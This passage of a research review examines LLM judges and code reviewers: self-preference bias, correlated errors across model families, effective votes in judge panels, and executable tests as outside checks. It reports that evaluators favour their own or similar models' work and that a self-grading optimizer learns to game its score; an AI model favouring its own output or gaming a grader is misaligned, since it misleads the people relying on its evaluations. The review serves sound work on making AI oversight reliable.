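Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 models and found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased. They also counted a model's tendency to mark down its own work as a bias, which is reasonable for a study of fairness but isn't self-preference in the sense used here.

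They found pairs of answers of equal quality and measured how often a model chose its own. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the answers' average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. But the two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of these pairs probably weren't equal. The scorers were made by OpenAI and Google, and any preference they had for their own families' answers would have affected which pairs counted as equal.

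### Whether vague criteria make it worse

Self-preference might be stronger when a criterion is vague, because the judge has more freedom to interpret it. Mikhailov and colleagues found some support for this, as judges favoured related models by 5.7 points on overall quality and 5.3 on naturalness, compared with 1.7 on safety. But the human annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons a tie, so there may have been little difference in safety for a judge to exaggerate.

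Pombal and colleagues found by far the largest self-preference effect on the coding problems, where every criterion had a definite answer. Precise wording can't prevent self-preference if the judge can't tell whether the code meets the criterion. A developer could require that the pool never sends a query twice, and GPT-5 could still miss the path in its own code that sends one twice.

Asking judges to compare answers on separate qualities, instead of giving one general verdict, seems to reduce self-preference somewhat. Yang and colleagues found that it fell by 31.5% on average. Less self-preference doesn't necessarily mean better grades, though. When Mikhailov and colleagues had judges assess each quality in a separate call, the judges' agreement with people hardly changed. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, they agreed with people less using separate calls than using a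 single call.

### Where a family ends

These studies need a rule for deciding which models are related, and most group them by developer. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found an effect they called preference leakage, in which a judge favours models trained on text the judge generated. Companies often train new models on the output of existing ones, so a judge may favour another company's model for the same reason it favours a smaller version of itself.

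If some of the supposedly unrelated models learned from the judge's output, the judge may be lenient towards them too. That would raise the average for unrelated models and make the self-preference ratio too low. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that most models probably share some training data or have learned from one another, and that nobody has settled how to measure this.

A shared developer doesn't guarantee similar judgments. In Mikhailov and colleagues' benchmark, two judges from the same family agreed with each other about as much (kappa 0.30) as two judges from different families (0.29). The exception was Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of nearly the same model, which had a kappa of 0.64.

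It may be better to treat relatedness as a matter of degree. One candidate is Awuni and colleagues' measure, which is based on how predictable each model's text is to the judge and ignores the models' names. It requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every company provides.

A developer can also test the generator and evaluator they plan to use, whatever families the models belong to. They could collect 50 faulty connection pools from the generator and 50 from other models, confirm the faults with tests, and count how many from each group the evaluator passes. If the evaluator behaved as GPT-5 did on LiveCodeBench, it would pass about 19 of the first group and one of the second. To detect a difference of only 6.7 points, the developer would need several hundred pools in each group.

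## How much independence a second evaluator adds

A test with faulty connection pools also measures the evaluator's independence, which is its chance of catching a fault that the generator missed. Only those faults matter in the loop, because the generator has already dealt with the rest.

Suppose the generator checks its code as it writes and misses 20% of possible faults, and the evaluator, tested on the same faults, also misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the faults. But if the evaluator misses 60% of what the generator missed, both miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%, three times as many. The evaluator's independence, meaning the share of the generator's misses that it catches, has fallen from 80% to 40%. It still catches 80% of all the faults because it catches 90% of those the generator would have avoided.

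Researchers more often report the correlation between two models' errors. If each misses a share *m* of the faults, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, a correlation of zero gives 4%, and a correlation of 0.5 gives the 12% in the example.

Independence in this sense depends on the evaluator's skill as well as its difference from the generator. A weak model from an unrelated company may have little in common with the generator and still catch few of its faults.

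### What each kind of separation can fix

Besides favouritism and shared errors, an evaluator may pass a fault that the generator missed because both models misinterpret the user's request in the same way. For example, both might interpret "automatic retry logic" as including queries that record payments, when the user didn't intend to include them.

| Separation | Favouritism | Shared error | Misread standard |
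|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt | Can make the evaluator stricter | Little help | Helps if the prompt adds the user's plans |
| Fresh context | Removes the author's arguments, but not its style | Little help | Little help |
| Different model, same family | Some help | Some help | Little help |
| Different family | More help | Some help | Little help |
| Panel of models | Dilutes one model's bias | Less help than its size suggests | Little help |
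| Executable check | Removes it from the verdict | Helps if the expected results are right | Helps if the test reflects what the user wants |
| Human reader | Removes the model's own bias | Much help from someone with the missing knowledge | Helps most if the reader is the user |

The easiest change is to give the second evaluator a new prompt. The prompt can include an instruction to look for faults instead of defending a design. Rajasekaran's evaluator for web applications became more sceptical after several rewrites of its prompt. The prompt can also state that the queries record payments, which the evaluator wouldn't learn from a change of model. But an evaluator that doesn't know which error a database library raises won't learn it from an instruction to be strict.

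A fresh context removes the conversation in which the author explained its choices. That seems to reduce inflated grades, as in the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, but there is little evidence that it helps a model find different faults. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this with 30 pieces of work, including Python code and tutorials. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each piece and planted five errors in it. A review in the original conversation and a fresh review had 59.9% of their findings in common, compared with 52.2% for two fresh reviews.

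Song's counts also allow a direct estimate of independence. One fresh review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. Of the 94 it missed, another fresh review by Claude found 8, or 9%. A review by GPT-5.4 found 29 of them, or 31%, compared with 43% of the full set.

That comparison probably overstates the benefit of changing models. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since Claude's other reviews were weak in general, finding at most 37 of the 150 errors. Many of Claude's reviews in the first run were also in English, while the program that counted matches relied partly on Korean keywords. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews together did almost as well as one from each model, at 52% against 57%, a difference that could be chance.

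Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared more kinds of pairing, using 37 models and nine benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the evaluator's benefit as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

A program can draw fresh answers until the evaluator accepts one. For the newer reasoning models in the study, the most a program could gain this way was largest when the evaluator came from a different model family, smaller when it was another model in the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from others in their family.

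One reason may be that these models had already checked their work while writing it. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. If a model has just checked an answer and missed a mistake, asking it to check again is unlikely to reveal much. None of the benchmarks involved writing code, so the gain could differ in size for code such as a connection pool.

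### The same mistakes from different companies

A model from another company is still far from fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, the first with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the second with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

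Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error. Even so, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics such as accuracy, agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same developer, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller one. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

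*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) connects these shared mistakes to grading. The study measures how similar two models are with a formula like Cohen's kappa, where chance agreement is the level that two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. The formula also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that favour different answers by a small margin count as fairly similar.

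Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

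This needn't involve favouritism, since shared errors would have the same effect. The relationship held for similar models in general, not just those from the same family. Goel and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't test whether changing a model's similarity to the evaluator changes its scores.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Those models are now old, but newer ones also make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

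With an error rate of about 8%, this means that when one of these judges was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, as in the worked example. Some of the overlap could come from mistaken labels, which matter more when the judges make so few errors. Whether two models came from the same company was a poor guide to their independence. Across the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

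### How many votes a panel is worth

If one unrelated evaluator adds limited independence, a developer might try several. A common formula for the effective number of independent votes among *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* is:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

By this measure, the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth 1.4 independent votes. The figure measures how much independent information the panel has, not how accurate its majority will be, so the panel can still be very accurate if its members are.

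*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a larger panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

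All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Some of the sentences they judged are ambiguous, so a few of the apparent errors may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

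The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In three other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer would need some trusted answers to identify the best member. But those answers would be worth collecting, since using one good member instead of the whole panel could save eight calls per draft.

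Pairs of judges from different families were only slightly less correlated than pairs from the same family (0.39 compared with about 0.44), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Kohli didn't test code review, where a longer task might give judges more chances to notice different faults.

Asking one judge several times adds even less independence. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same model on one benchmark. Taking five votes from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

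A panel may still help against favouritism, as it did for GPT-5's code in the tests by Pombal and colleagues. But judges can share the same errors, so a developer should measure whether extra judges catch anything the first one misses before paying for them.

### A different source of truth

All of these models still judge the draft against their own understanding. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that a reviewer also needs an outside standard, because even a very different model can't infer a rule that nobody wrote down. In one small experiment, four AI coding tools reviewed functions that broke specialised rules. Each tool reviewed each function five times.

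One function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the mistake every time. The other three tools never did, and Claude described the swapped figures as correct. Here, a reviewer from a different model family supplied the missing knowledge. But all four tools missed a broken rule about medical diagnosis codes in all 20 reviews, so a panel of all four would have approved that function unanimously.

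Executable tests caught all five planted faults, but whoever wrote each test already knew where the fault was and targeted it. The experiment shows that a test can supply knowledge the models lack. It doesn't show how often developers will think to write such a test.

Independence also depends on who writes the expected results. If the model that wrote the connection pool also writes its tests, it may assume in both that a failed query is safe to repeat. The pool would then pass its tests even though repeating queries charges customers twice. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by models reflected the models' own patterns of error. Running such a test gives a result that doesn't depend on opinion, but the test still contains the mistaken assumption.

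### Agreement with people

For qualities that no test can settle, a developer may be tempted to trust a grade because several models agree on it. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show why this is risky. Five models and three people graded 1,182 answers to everyday questions in Indian languages. The study measured the average correlation between pairs of graders:

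| What they graded | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Made-up content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Meeting the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

The models agreed with each other about acceptable language as much as people did, but agreement between a model and a person was only 58% as high. On the checkable requirements, that figure was 88%. The models therefore seem to share a view of good language that differs from people's. Averaging more of their grades would measure that view more reliably, but the result would not necessarily be closer to what people want.

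The study calls its criterion for made-up content subjective, which is debatable, and none of the evaluated work was code. But "excellent" is more like "acceptable language" than like a checkable requirement. If three models all rate a connection pool EXCELLENT, they may share a preference for extra settings and long explanations that the user doesn't have.

A human reader can differ from the generator in ways that another model may not. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research rather than the same questions, and it describes how people differ from each other, not from models. A person can also share the generator's mistake, especially if the code looks polished. For the misread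 standard, though, the best reader is the user, who can say what the queries do.

*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a Google tool that helps coding agents improve other AI agents. The tool never lets "whatever proposes a fix" grade that fix. A separate evaluation service scores the result, and a person approves the changes. Melnyk and Dai argue that an optimizer that grades itself learns to game the score.

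In Melnyk and Dai's main example, a travel-planning agent ignored users' changes of plan in 21% of cases. The coding agent proposed three more sentences of instructions, and the figure fell to 5%. However, the coding agent had also written the rubric that defined an ignored change, so only the grading was independent. If the coding agent had misunderstood the user's worry, the independent service would have measured the wrong thing. The user's approval of the plan was the main protection against that. Melnyk and Dai describe the scores as a directional signal, not as the truth.

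### Keeping the same model or changing it

There is a reasonable case for letting one model do both jobs. The strongest available model may be the only one that can follow a difficult piece of code, and a developer can learn one model's habits and tune its evaluation prompt to match. In Song's experiment, Claude reviewed its own family's code better than any other company's model did. It scored 40.7% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 37.2% for the best GPT-5.4 arrangement, though Song didn't test whether the difference was more than chance. On tutorials, however, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%.

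Using one model can also take less work, since a second company's model may need its own account and prompt tuning. If the leading models share many of their errors, changing the evaluator may help only modestly.

The strongest reason to use a different model as the evaluator is to catch faults that remain after the first model has checked its own work. A stricter prompt can stop a model from excusing a fault it has noticed, but it doesn't help if the model still doesn't see the fault. When a model is as lenient towards its own failing code as GPT-5 was in the tests by Pombal and colleagues, even a slightly more independent evaluator would be worthwhile.

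If two models are about equally capable, the evidence favours using the one unrelated to the generator as the evaluator, at least until the developer has compared them on known faults. This advice is harder to apply when the unrelated model is weaker.

### When the unrelated evaluator is weaker

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case on 116 medium and hard programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote a solution to every problem, and each model then reviewed both sets of solutions. The reviewers couldn't run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

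| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed as many of Claude's failing drafts as Claude did, so using an unrelated reviewer brought no visible gain in independence. There were only ten failing drafts, though, which is too few to be sure. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 good drafts, in one case by replacing a working method with one that failed.

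The effect of a review on the pass rate depends on both kinds of change. If a share *p* of drafts already work, and the reviewer fixes a share *f* of the failing drafts and breaks a share *b* of the working ones, then:

change in pass rate = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pb*

GPT-5.5 broke about 12% of Claude's working drafts and fixed 30% of the failing ones. Those rates would have raised the pass rate of a generator that was right only 40% of the time by about 13 points. But a better generator produces more working drafts that can be broken and fewer failing ones to fix. Claude was right 91% of the time, so GPT-5.5 would have had to break fewer than 3% of its working drafts to avoid lowering the pass rate.

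Adding GPT-5.5's review to Claude also raised the cost per problem from about 23 cents to 38 cents. Claude alone also beat the combination of GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, which cost 44 cents per problem. A developer who can use either model should therefore choose the better generator before paying for a reviewer.

A weaker evaluator may reject correct code because it would have got the answer wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their leaderboard data, where judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. The generator may be able to resist a bad suggestion, since an evaluator in a loop normally sends back comments instead of a rewritten program, but a loop that requires a pass will continue until the evaluator passes the code.

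Weak judges can still help. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 votes, and its majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% on their own. On a set of safety questions, however, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%. The small models' different mistakes were more useful where the leading models were less reliable.

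A developer whose only unrelated evaluator is a weaker one could limit the harm from mistaken objections by requiring evidence for each one. For example, if the evaluator reports that the connection pool lends out dead connections, it must also supply a test that drops a connection and borrows it again. The program runs that test, and the generator changes the class only if the test fails.
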